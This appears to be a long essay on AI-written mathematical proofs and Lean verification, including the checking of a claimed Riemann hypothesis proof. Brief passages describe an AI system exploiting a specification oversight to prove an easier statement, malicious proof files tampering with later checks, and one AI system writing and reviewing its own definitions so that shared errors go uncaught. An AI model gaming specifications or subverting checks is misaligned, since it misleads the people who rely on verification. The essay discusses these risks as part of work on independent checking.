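Some of the strongest advocates of understanding accept that users of mathematics can often do without it. Bessis thinks it would be rational to spend $10 billion on computing to solve the equations of plasma containment if that brought fusion power sooner, even if nobody understood the solution for another century or two. He would not say the same about the Riemann hypothesis. Thurston also grants that mathematicians sometimes want an accepted result only to quote it.

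In pure mathematics, knowing that a statement is true has many uses, even if nobody knows why it is true. Jaffe and Quinn describe a kind of paper that proves what would follow if a famous conjecture, such as the Riemann hypothesis, were true. A certified proof of the conjecture turns all those consequences into theorems at once, whether or not anyone understands the proof.

Archimedes, Newton, Gauss and von Neumann took a deep interest in the uses of mathematics, so it would be odd to treat applications as beneath a real mathematician. *Math after AI* (2026) contrasts their interest with one mathematician's call for "total opposition to artificial mathematics", which fits a view of mathematics as a human art.

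Cohn answers that understanding and usefulness are inseparable. He argues that people outside mathematics seldom ask the question whose answer would help them most, and that a mathematician who gives an answer without explanation is unlikely to give them what they need. For this reason, applied mathematics often requires close collaboration. With the drone software that John D. Cook examined, for example, somebody had to understand both the theorem and the aircraft to see that a valid safety guarantee was of little use.

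But "inseparable" is too strong, because once somebody has found the right question, a certified answer can be useful without an explanation. Leonardo de Moura can run his faster program without understanding the proof that it always gives the same results as his slow one. Cohn's example of an impenetrable solution is Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of whole numbers a, b and c where a + b = c. Cohn says that even if the proof is valid, it has had little impact because other mathematicians have not been able to understand it fully. A Lean proof would change that, since number theorists could immediately use the many results they have already derived from the conjecture. But they would still lack Mochizuki's methods, which they would need for the next problem.

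The reply therefore works for people who already know what they want to ask. It is much weaker for research mathematicians, who often choose a problem because they expect to learn something by solving it. Cohn tried for years to solve the sphere-packing problem in eight dimensions before Maryna Viazovska did. He considers her solution a clear gain for him too, because it opened up many lines of work he could contribute to. Learning only that the known packing is the best possible would have surprised few people.

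### Credit for explanation

If mathematicians reward the wrong thing, they can change what they reward. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Mark Braverman (2026) objects that asking what will happen to mathematics makes mathematicians spectators, and he wants them to decide what they want to happen. Bessis suggests a public scale for rating systems' mathematical ability, like the one for self-driving cars. A company whose system solved every problem in a test might then have to announce that the system had reached level 3 out of 10.

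In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026) makes the most developed proposal about credit, which is to give a new and compelling "motivated explanation" the kind of academic credit that has gone to proofs of open problems. Sanderson makes math videos for the public and admits that a cynic could call the proposal self-serving, though he works outside academia and would gain no credit from it himself.

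A motivated explanation shows how someone could have thought of an idea. A proof typically begins with definitions, while a motivated explanation introduces a definition only after the reader has seen a problem that calls for it. It may also start from an idea that turns out to be wrong. The derivative can again serve as an example. A stone falls about 5t² metres in t seconds, and someone wants to know its speed after exactly one second. The obvious idea is to divide distance by time, but at a single instant both are zero. Over the next tenth of a second the average speed is 10.5 metres per second, and over the next hundredth it is 10.05. The averages approach 10, and the reader can now see the purpose of the formal definition, which uses ε and δ to make "approach" precise.

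Mathematicians already write exposition, but they have often looked down on it. Bessis quotes G. H. Hardy, who called it "work for second-rate minds". Timothy Gowers spent about half his working time for five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, whose survey articles Sanderson regards as models of exposition. Gowers has said he probably would not have had the chance without a Fields Medal.

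Credit of this sort would directly address the stalled fields that Thurston and Jaffe and Quinn described, because it would reward people for making a machine's theorem understandable. But it would be harder to award. "There will never be Lean for motivated explanations," Sanderson writes. His practical alternative is to ask of each new idea whether the reader can see where it came from. Only someone who knows the subject can apply that test well, so it takes up the experts' time that formal checking was supposed to save. Models may also learn to write good explanations, and then this credit would lose its value too, though readers would still have the explanations.

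The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) is the broadest statement of what mathematicians want. It grew out of a conference in Leiden in September 2025, and a working group of 16 people, including Kra, published it the following June. It has more than 2,600 signatories and the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. The declaration describes proofs as valuable because they confer the highest degree of certainty and impart understanding of why a conclusion is true, and its recommendations cover both.

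Individual mathematicians should disclose the AI tools they use, find and credit the earlier work behind a result, and supply formal proofs where feasible and appropriate. Mathematical organizations should hold automated results to standards that might include formal verification and "human descriptions of central arguments". They should also insist on peer-reviewed publication, with press releases and blog posts only as a supplement. The paper suggests that keeping to these values may be worth a delay in results.

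The *Leiden Declaration* says that human authors keep sole responsibility for the "correctness and adequacy" of their arguments. A Lean certificate makes it fairly easy to answer for correctness, but it is hard to see how anyone could answer for the adequacy of an argument that no person has followed.

Meeting the request for human descriptions would also take a lot of work. OpenAI released 722 articles in one day, and explaining the central argument of each would probably take specialists longer than refereeing it, because they would have to find the idea as well as confirm the steps. This delay would do less harm than a delay in checking, because other people can rely on a certified theorem before anyone has explained it.

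## The view that formal checking moves the human task elsewhere

On a third view, a proof assistant checks the steps of a proof but leaves people to judge the definitions, the statement, the paper that goes with the code and the checker itself. Even someone who wants only certainty from a proof, and no explanation, has to decide whether the machine has proved the right thing. If these judgments need the same scarce experts, formal checking moves the validator's dilemma without resolving it. Computer scientists had much the same argument about software in the 1970s.

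### The argument of 1979

Program verification means writing a specification, a precise description of what a program should do, and proving formally that the program meets it. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, predicted that it would fail. (Two of the three returned to the subject in 2026 with *The Industrialization of Noise*.)

They began by arguing that a proof alone does little to make mathematicians believe a theorem. In their account, its author explains the proof to colleagues at a blackboard and writes it up if they find it plausible. Referees read it, and then other mathematicians put it in their own words, generalize it and use it in their own proofs. Mathematicians come to believe the theorem if it holds up through this whole process. For example, they reformulated Euler's formula for solids for almost two hundred years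 before it reached its present form. The formula is V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces (for a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2).

Mathematicians also find one another's errors this way, though not always. An American and a Japanese group of topologists once announced contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find a mistake in the other's. A third group then produced a proof that supported the Americans. De Millo and his co-authors told this story to show how little a proof settles, but it now seems more like an argument for proof assistants, which would have rejected at least one of the two contradictory proofs.

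A formal verification gets no such treatment. In their scenario, a programmer gives a verifier 300 lines of code and comes back to 20,000 lines of proof and the message "VERIFIED". Nobody will sketch those lines on a napkin, simplify them or borrow an idea from them. People can believe them blindly or not at all. Benjamin Friedman makes a recent form of this objection in Proofs and Prompts, where he complains that trusting Lean is an appeal to authority.

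De Millo and colleagues' other objection was about the specification. People's requirements for a program are informal, while the program itself is formal, so no formal proof can fully bridge the gap between them. The gap is small for a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, but it can be enormous in working software. The French national railway's payroll, for example, used more than 3,000 pay rates. Specifications were also often about as long as the systems they described. De Millo and colleagues added that proving a program meets its specification is useful only if the two were produced independently. This condition matters more now that one AI system can write both.

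### Reception and failed predictions

According to Koenig's *Social Processes and the Design of Programming Languages* (2014), the paper "ignited a firestorm" among software engineers. De Millo and colleagues republished it for mathematicians in *The Mathematical Intelligencer* in 1980. The letters in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979) range from delighted to exasperated. A manager in business computing was grateful to learn why he need not wait for formal proofs of his programs. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied that a theorem either follows from the axioms or does not, and that mathematicians do not settle the matter by "a general election".

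W. D. Maurer, who taught program verification, wrote the most detailed reply. He conceded that one can prove that a program meets its specification but not that the specification is what the users wanted. He gave less weight to the complaint that nobody would read the proofs, pointing out that nobody reads the machine instructions a compiler produces either, yet people trust the compiler.

In two other letters, Harvey Abramson and Joshua Turner anticipated today's worries about AI. Abramson asked what would verify the verifier, what would verify that, and so on. Turner observed that a specification precise enough for a machine is itself a kind of program, and can contain mistakes like any other. A verifier can therefore show only that two pieces of code agree, and both may differ from what anyone intended.

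Several of the paper's predictions failed. It said that fully automatic verifiers were out of the question, that a verifier would never return "VERIFIED" for a real program, and that no community could form around verifications because nobody would want to read anyone else's. Thirty years later, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, cited verified compilers, hardware components and parts of operating systems, as well as formal proofs of the four-colour theorem and the prime number theorem. Mathlib's contributors are the kind of community the paper had ruled out. They constantly use one another's theorems and seldom need to read the proofs.

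The objection about specifications has lasted better. In *A Polemical Overreach?*, Lipton (2019) admitted mixed feelings about the paper but still asked, "Who proves that the specification is correct?" A reader replied by citing CompCert, a C compiler. Researchers had used about six years of processor time trying to make it produce wrong code and found no errors in the verified part, although they found bugs in every other compiler they tested. As the reader said, this does not prove that the specification is right, but it is good evidence that verification improves software.

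The 1979 paper was also much less critical of mathematics than of software on this point. It says that important mathematical problems are usually easy to state, and that one can explain the four-colour theorem precisely to a child. Its objection therefore applies to a formal theorem only to the extent that the theorem's statement is long or obscure.

### What else has to be right

Today's version of the view starts from five things that have to be right besides the steps of the proof: the formal statement, the definitions it uses, the match between the code and the paper, the checker, and the computer that runs the checker.

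Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. This is a specification error, a formal statement that does not match what mathematicians meant. People would soon notice this one, because nobody could prove the statement. An error that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. Anyone who knows both Lean and the subject can check a short statement in minutes.

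The definitions can be far longer. In November 2026 a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needed over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. Human reviewers vouch for the definitions in Mathlib, but Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked Tau Ceti's definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification.

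Someone must also compare the code with the paper. According to the Xena post, about 38 of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October have code that does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. Even when the statements match, the prose may contain a mistake that the code avoids. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that checking an AI system's formalization in Lean does not guarantee a correct natural-language proof. Nobody has general responsibility for comparing code with papers. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists several separate efforts to compare OpenAI's formal statements with its manuscripts.

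The developers of Lean and of the external checkers vouch for these programs, which have had soundness bugs. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) describes a false refutation of the Collatz conjecture that both Lean's kernel and a separately written checker accepted.

A correct checker can still give a wrong answer if the computer is faulty or the compiler that built the checker has a bug. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes a cautious mode that also runs a version of the kernel designed to stop if the computer's memory becomes corrupted. Normally the person who runs the check vouches for the machine. But when Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat formalization, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic, whose proof it was, gave him access to one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.

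### When AI writes every part

The argument is strongest when the same AI system supplies most of these parts. Levent Alpöge made the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Claude models also wrote con-leche, one of the checkers that accepted the proof, under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO. They also wrote the proof that con-leche is consistent. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. People wrote the main statement in that case, but AI systems could write that too, as they wrote the definitions in Tau Ceti.

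Suppose a system misunderstands a concept but makes no other mistakes. Its definition will describe the wrong concept, and it will give a valid proof of a theorem about that concept. If the same system reviews the definition, it will probably approve it. Adding more checkers does not help, since they would all check the same wrong statement. The definition, theorem, proof and review agree because they have a common source, which is why the 1979 paper called for specifications with independent origins. Somebody outside the system has to judge whether the definition captures the concept and whether the statement matches the theorem in the paper being formalized. Somebody also has to judge whether the property proved of the checker is the one its users need.

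The classification of finite simple groups shows how hard this can be. Buzzard considers the existence of Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that its statement is right. The proof is good evidence against one kind of error. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a faulty definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and nobody could prove it. But if a definition were so loose that one entry on the list covered every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivial and the proof would still pass. Ruling this out takes people who know these groups from working with them. The validator's dilemma therefore returns here, and it gets worse if fewer people keep those skills.

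Abramson's endless series of verifiers is less of a problem. De Moura explains that Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent. This does not give absolute certainty, but separately written checkers can at least test one another. No program can test a definition this way, because the meaning mathematicians intended may not exist in a form that a program could compare with the definition.

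### A few lines that many theorems share

Supporters of formal checking reply that people have much less to judge than before. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, is two lines long. It concerns the zeta function, ζ, whose zeros are closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. In words, if ζ(s) = 0 for a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is ½.

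This statement was written independently of the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) reported on it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, the year before Alpöge's release. They also describe an embarrassing slip in the first version, which did not exclude s = 1. ζ has no value there, but functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Lean's convention that 1/0 = 0 gave ζ(1) a value that nobody had chosen. After Buzzard posted about the statement on Twitter, he and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that it was trivially false if that value was 0. The value turned out to be about −0.98, so the statement had been right by luck, and the present version excludes s = 1. People found the problem because the statement was short and public.

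The table shows how long a careful reader would take to read the statement, the library code behind it and the proof, at one minute per line, eight hours a day and 250 days a year.

| What the person reads | Lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis | 2 | 2 minutes |
| All the statements in the release, with the list of axioms | 24 | 24 minutes |
| Mathlib's code for zeta and related functions | about 7,500 | about 16 working days |
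| The whole proof | about 17 million | about 140 years |

The count of 24 comes from Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* (2026), and the 7,500 is the sum of the figures that Loeffler and Stoll give for the parts of their project. Much of that code is proofs, which a reader can skip. Mathlib also has proofs of familiar facts about its zeta function, such as ζ(2) = π²/6. A wrongly defined function would be unlikely to satisfy these facts, so the proofs give a reader good reason to trust the definition without studying how it works.

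Counting declarations, the named definitions and theorems in a file, gives a less favorable ratio. Sutherland gives 51,692 for the file of statements and 1,468,418 for the proof, or about 1 to 28. But the smaller file includes everything down to basic objects such as numbers, which every user of Mathlib relies on.

This sharing is the best part of the reply. Once people have examined the definition of ζ, they can use it in any number of theorems, and using it also tests it. Loeffler and Stoll report that one of their formulas was unexpectedly used in verified software for privacy-preserving computation at Amazon. De Millo and his co-authors thought that people come to believe theorems by reading, reusing and generalizing them. Definitions in Mathlib go through much the same process, even when nobody reads the proofs that use them.

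However, two lines is close to the best case. At a minute a line, the 5,600 lines behind the classification of finite simple groups would take about 12 working days to read, far longer than refereeing a typical paper. That is still much less reading than the original proof, which Asperti and colleagues put at over 10,000 pages in 500 journal articles, but somebody has to do it. De Moura reports that Tau Ceti already has over 3 million lines, more than Mathlib has gathered in nine years, and it is growing fast. If AI systems write definitions faster than people can review them, more theorems will depend on definitions that nobody has checked.

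A check also has to be repeated when the underlying definitions change. A shorter version of the Riemann hypothesis proof uses a different version of Mathlib. Its statements are worded the same, but Artificial Wasteland reports that some of the definitions behind them have changed and that Sutherland had not formally checked that the two versions are equivalent.

### What each side would have to show

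People who think the dilemma returns need to show more than that someone must still read the formal statement, because reading two lines is not much of a burden. They need to show that specification errors are common in the formal statements AI systems write, that people miss these errors when they check the statements in practice, and that catching them takes the same few specialists who would otherwise have refereed the proofs. An example of a theorem that mathematicians accepted because of a Lean check, and that later turned out to be about something else, would help their case a great deal.

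Opponents of this view cannot rely on the Riemann hypothesis as an example, because its statement is unusually short and it drew unusual attention. They would have to show, for ordinary AI-written theorems, that people outside the system had examined the definitions in much less time than refereeing would have taken. The theorems that passed would also have to contain fewer mistakes, including in their statements, than papers that human referees have approved.

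## How the Riemann hypothesis proof was checked in a day

On November 20, 2026, the day after Anthropic went public, the company's mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He released the proof only as Lean code, with 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*. Alpöge wrote that a prose version drafted with Claude had run past 250,000 pages and that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument, according to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof is correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People on every side of the dispute about formal checking now cite the case.

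The hypothesis is about the zeta function. When s is greater than 1, ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and Bernhard Riemann extended the function to every complex number except 1. In 1859 he conjectured that every zero of the function has real part ½, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. If he was right, the number of primes up to a given size stays about as close to its expected value as possible.

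Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions on the Xena blog for anyone judging AI-written Lean code. Does the formal statement match the theorem? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a kernel bug? The joint statement answers them in that order.

The Riemann hypothesis proof was simpler to check because it came without a paper. As Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, people had only the Lean statement to examine. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came with both a manuscript and Lean code, and *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* argues that the two do not correspond.

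### Does the formal statement match the hypothesis?

Alpöge's main theorem uses a statement that was already in Mathlib. Here it is, with a comment added to each clause:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ)                            -- for every complex number s,
    (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)            -- if zeta is zero at s,
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))   -- and s is not -2, -4, -6, ...
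    (_ : s ≠ 1),                       -- and s is not 1,
    s.re = 1 / 2                       -- then the real part of s is 1/2
```

The zeta function is zero at every negative even number. These points are the trivial zeros, and the hypothesis makes no claim about them. Without the clause that excludes them, s = −2 would be a counterexample. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the clause uses n + 1 instead of n to make n = 0 give −2.

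The first version lacked the clause excluding s = 1. The zeta function has no value at 1, so Mathlib assigns it a placeholder there, (γ − log 4π)/2, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. Loeffler and Stoll needed a "lengthy and quite delicate computation" to find this value. Since it is not 0, the condition ζ(s) = 0 already rules out s = 1, and the extra clause makes no difference. Artificial Wasteland gives a Lean proof that the statements with and without the clause are equivalent.

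The last name to check is `riemannZeta`, which has a long definition. A reader does not need to read the definition, because Mathlib contains proofs that the function is differentiable at every complex number except 1 and equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … wherever the real part of s is greater than 1. Only one function on the complex numbers other than 1 has both properties, so Mathlib's function can differ from Riemann's only at 1.

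Maier reports another check, which avoids complex numbers. Under Robin's inequality, the divisors of any whole number n above 5,040 add up to less than e^γ × n × log log n. The divisors of 10,080, for example, add up to 39,312, and the bound is about 39,878. Mathematicians already knew that the inequality is true for all such n exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. Alpöge's proof, combined with existing Lean code, also yields the inequality. A reader who doubts Mathlib's definition of the zeta function can therefore read a statement about divisors instead and rely on the older theorem that connects it to the Riemann hypothesis.

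Loeffler and Stoll wrote their statement before any proof existed, so they could not have tailored it to one. They warned in 2025 that an AI system might exploit an oversight in some uninteresting corner case to prove "a superficially similar but much easier statement", and that mathematicians might then believe the real conjecture had been settled. The missing clause at 1 could have been such an oversight. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, experts in both Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the statement by the time of Alpöge's release.

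### Does the code compile?

Lean compiles the code by reading every file, running the commands in it and building the proof terms. Andrew Sutherland of MIT had compiled all 175,187 files without an error by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release, according to Sutherland's log. Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University compiled them next, and dozens of people had reported the same result by the time of the certification.

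A Lean file can run other programs while it compiles, so a malicious one could delete the user's files or tamper with later checks. To guard against this, volunteers also compiled the proof in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the network and the rest of the machine. Maier reports that this build produced exactly the same proof as the ordinary one. Sutherland also compared the 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies and found them identical byte for byte, so nobody had changed a definition in the library.

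Once someone has compiled the code, Lean can export the proof as a data file containing the proof terms but none of the commands that built them. The communities call this file "inert" because reading it cannot run any code the author wrote. The file is 61.6 gigabytes, or 7.7 compressed. Anyone who downloads it can skip the compiling, but needs about 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 gigabytes of disk space to run the official checks. An ordinary laptop cannot run them, but many university departments have a machine that can.

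### Does the code prove that statement?

Suppose the release had contained its own definition of `riemannZeta`, as the function that equals 1 everywhere. That function has no zeros, so it would be very easy to prove a theorem that all its zeros have real part ½. The theorem could still have the right name and look right on the page.

Lean's *Comparator*, the separate tool that Lean's developers recommend for unreviewed AI-written proofs, rules out such tricks. The person who wants to be convinced supplies a challenge file, which contains the statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. The author of the proof supplies a solution file. Comparator then does the following:

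1. It compiles each file in a sandbox and exports the result.
2. It goes through every definition that the challenge statement uses, directly or through other definitions, and confirms that the solution has the same one.
3. It confirms that the proof uses only the axioms on a permitted list.
4. It passes the solution to Lean's kernel and, if the user wishes, to other kernels.

Comparing the definitions would expose the fake zeta function. The challenge file imports only Mathlib, so `riemannZeta` in that file can only refer to Mathlib's function.

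The guarantee holds only if the challenge file and everything it imports are trustworthy and the user has not already compiled the solution on the same machine, because the solution could have altered the challenge. The challenge must also leave no important blanks. Lean's developers give the example of a challenge in which the solver must fill in whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false. A solver could write "the Riemann hypothesis" in the blank and prove that the hypothesis is true exactly when it is true. This would pass every automatic test, so a person or some other checker has to look at what the solver wrote.

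The challenge for Alpöge's proof had no blanks. Sutherland's copy of the challenge matched one in a separate public repository. Comparator and con-leche, an external checker with an independently written version of the comparison, both found that the theorem in the release was the one stated in Mathlib.

### Is the proof valid?

After the false refutation of the Collatz conjecture in July, nobody wanted to rely on one kernel. Alpöge's code was another reason for caution, because some of its commands skip the checks that Lean normally makes before a proof reaches the kernel, leaving the kernel as the only safeguard.

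Lean's kernel had accepted every file by about 18:17 UTC on November 20. The external checker nanoda accepted the whole export at 19:05, after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Con-leche finished at 21:19, after just over three minutes on 64 threads. It comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that set theory is consistent. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he had only just created the checker. A fourth program, lean4lean, finished at about 21:55. Five files had hit its step limit, but they passed after Sutherland raised it.

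The copies of con-leche and con-ron (its Rust translation) that come with Lean could not process the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. This failure did not indicate a mistake in the proof, and a newer version of con-leche handled the definition. No checker rejected the proof. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance that "anything is fishy here is approximately ...".

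The certification was published before every run had finished. The communities list Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export, but on the morning of November 22, Maier still described that run as unfinished. He said the same of the kernel stages of the Comparator run on the main proof, which Buzzard had said he was waiting for. Lean's kernel uses a single thread and takes many hours to check a file of this size. The discrepancy matters little, since the same kernel had already accepted all the files one by one, several other kernels had accepted the export, and a complete Comparator run had passed on the version that yields Robin's inequality.

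A few days later Anthropic released a 76,000-line rewrite of the proof that made the full procedure easier to run. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Comparator took five hours and that all six kernels accepted the rewritten proof. Rubinstein ran the check without the sandbox because the computing cluster did not allow it, but Sutherland's runs inside a sandbox had the same result.

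### The generalized hypothesis

Alpöge's release also proves a more general theorem, about Dirichlet L-functions. These are variants of the zeta function in which the terms have coefficients that follow a repeating pattern. The pattern 1, 0, −1, 0, for example, gives

1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …

and this function helps to describe how the odd primes divide into those that leave remainder 1 after division by 4 and those that leave remainder 3. The generalized hypothesis is that every zero of such a function with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part ½.

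Mathlib has definitions of these L-functions, which Loeffler and Stoll's project also supplied, but the statements about their zeros came with the release. Other people had not had years to find any mistakes in them. Comparator could confirm that the theorems matched those statements, but people had to take more care in checking that the statements were correct.

The word "strictly" matters because the release's statement would have been false if it had also allowed real part 0. For example, the pattern 1, 0, which keeps only the odd numbers, has the L-function (1 − 1/2ˢ) × ζ(s). The part in brackets is zero whenever 2ˢ = 1, which happens at infinitely many points, all with real part 0. Artificial Wasteland found that even the narrower statement, about primitive characters, needs the strict inequality, because some of those functions are zero at s = 0.

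A condition that excludes too much is more dangerous, because it makes a theorem weaker and easier to prove. The release also excludes zeros with real part 1 or more, but this doesn't weaken the theorem, because Mathlib already had a proof that there are none.

Rubinstein published an explanation of why the release's five theorems amount to the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization, and searched all the source files for anything that might bring in an unproved assumption. Rubinstein then compiled the code from Alpöge's published archive on servers at the University of Waterloo and ran it through Lean's kernel and nanoda. These checks finished on November 21 with no errors, and the five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland's comparison with con-leche also covered all five theorems.

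The communities' certificate names only the Riemann hypothesis. The release proves nothing about the wider families of functions, such as Dedekind zeta functions and automorphic L-functions, that mathematicians often include in the phrase "generalized Riemann hypothesis".

### What made one day enough

The people who checked Alpöge's proof read about twenty lines and had machines check the rest. Even at ten pages an hour, a pace few referees would attempt with research mathematics, reading the 250,000-page prose version once would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work. One expert had already spent months reading a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written by a person and posted the same day as Alpöge's.

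The people who checked the proof needed to know Lean, the zeta function and how to run very large computing jobs, but not the Iwasawa theory or the theta lifts on which the argument depends. This is the best evidence so far that mathematicians can establish that a theorem is true without the skills it would take to find the proof, which the validator's dilemma seems to rule out.

But much of the work was already done. Loeffler and Stoll had written the statement, other people had found a flaw in it, and the checking tools were ready. Checking a formal proof of the Hodge conjecture would take more than a day, because someone would first have to examine the long definitions behind its statement.

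The proof was also famous enough for dozens of people to stop what they were doing and lend their machines. More than a month after OpenAI's October release, Buzzard wrote that people had not yet answered all four questions for many of its papers. He had no reason to think that any of the tests would fail, but people hadn't run them.

The checks also did not explain why the hypothesis is true. According to Torres, Terence Tao compared three AI-assisted results announced on November 20 and ranked this one last for how far anyone had "digested" it. De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They define a proof as something that people can share and that gives them insight, which would disqualify the Lean code. The communities that certified the code do not require this of a proof, but they also end their statement by looking forward to work that explains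 the code's new ideas.

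## How many errors refereed mathematics contains

The Riemann hypothesis proof passed its checks in a day. Most published mathematics has instead been checked by a referee who spends eight to ten hours on a paper, and by readers who complain later if they find something wrong. Formal checking has to do better than this, and how hard that is depends on what counts as an error. People who disagree about whether the literature is reliable are often counting different things. A misprint is a slip that a competent reader corrects almost without noticing, such as a missing minus sign. A repairable gap is a step that does not follow as written in the proof of a true theorem. A false theorem is one that has a counterexample.

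### Cases that turned mathematicians towards formal proof

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem that mathematicians accepted for eleven years. Suppose every country on a map is coloured except one, which has neighbours of all four colours. Kempe started from a red neighbour, followed the connected chain of red and green countries, and swapped the two colours along it. If the chain never reached a green neighbour, red was now free for the last country. If it did, it formed a barrier that let him make a similar swap with the other two colours. When the last country had five neighbours, he sometimes needed two swaps. In 1890 Percy Heawood disproved this step with a map on which either swap works alone, but doing both gives adjoining countries the same colour.

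Heawood's map could still be coloured with four colours, so he had refuted Kempe's proof but not the theorem. No one proved the theorem until 1976, when Appel and Haken completed a computer proof that relied heavily on Kempe's chains. Georges Gonthier formalized a later version of their proof in Coq in 2005.

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, came to formal proof through his own mistakes. In 1991 he and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem about describing shapes, up to continuous deformation, by algebraic objects called ∞-groupoids. In October 1998 Carlos Simpson posted a counterexample, but he could not say which step of the published proof was wrong, so it was unclear which side had made the mistake. Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered a similar criticism and convinced each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky believed the theorem until the autumn of 2013.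 In *Publications*, the list of papers on his website, he warned readers that the theorem is false and that the error "probably lies in the proof of Lemma 3.4".

Voevodsky had made another mistake in a paper from the early 1990s, which several groups of mathematicians studied in seminars without noticing it. The mistake came to light in 1999–2000, when he lectured on the material in Princeton and Pierre Deligne checked every step. A key lemma could not be saved as stated, but a weaker and more complicated one was enough for all the applications. The corrected argument appeared in 2006.

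Voevodsky worried about what happens when proofs rest on other proofs. He told Quanta Magazine (2015) that the growing size and complexity of mathematics created "a danger of an accumulation of mistakes". If a theorem depends on 50 earlier results, and each has an independent 1% chance of being false, the chance that all 50 are true is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. This estimate is too pessimistic, because the results that people use most are also the ones they test most. But errors do spread. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) includes one in a refereed journal that led at least one later author who relied on it to make further errors.

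The referees of the proof of the Kepler conjecture openly admitted that they could not finish checking it. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced the proof in 1998. It combined a long text with over 50,000 lines of Hales's computer code, and Ferguson repeated many of the calculations with 137,000 lines of his own. The referees ran a seminar on it in Budapest for three years. According to the editors, whom *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) quotes, every assertion the referees tested turned out to be essentially correct, but the nature of the proof "makes it hard for humans to check every step reliably". The referees came away with a "strong degree of conviction", and the journal published the full proof in 2006.

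In January 2003, before his proof of the Kepler conjecture was published, Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to prove it formally. While preparing a more detailed text for the project, the team found that one argument in the original proof was incomplete. Hales had assumed without loss of generality that certain regions were simple polygons, and justifying this took about a dozen new pages. Most of the other errata were minor. The team completed the formal proof in 2014, using a combination of the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle, and *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) describes it.

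Flyspeck confirmed the theorem, but not the proof that the referees had read. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024), Hales writes that the original was "completely transformed during formalization". Each week he asked whether it would help more to revise the mathematics or to formalize what existed, and until shortly before the end he always concluded that revision would. The referees were therefore right about the conjecture and right not to fully guarantee the proof.

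### Counting errors after publication

One way to turn such cases into a rate is to count the corrections that journals publish, as Joseph Grcar did for mathematics in 2013. This count includes only mistakes that somebody noticed, the author admitted and the editor agreed to print. *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (Lamport, 2022) reports that Grcar himself said few errors come to light this way. Some editors may be part of the reason. In *Reliable Research Literature*, a letter to the American Mathematical Society's *Notices*, Cain (2007) complained that some journals did nothing about serious errors that readers reported, or even obstructed the corrections. A journal may therefore print few corrections because its editors are unhelpful, and not only because its authors are careful.

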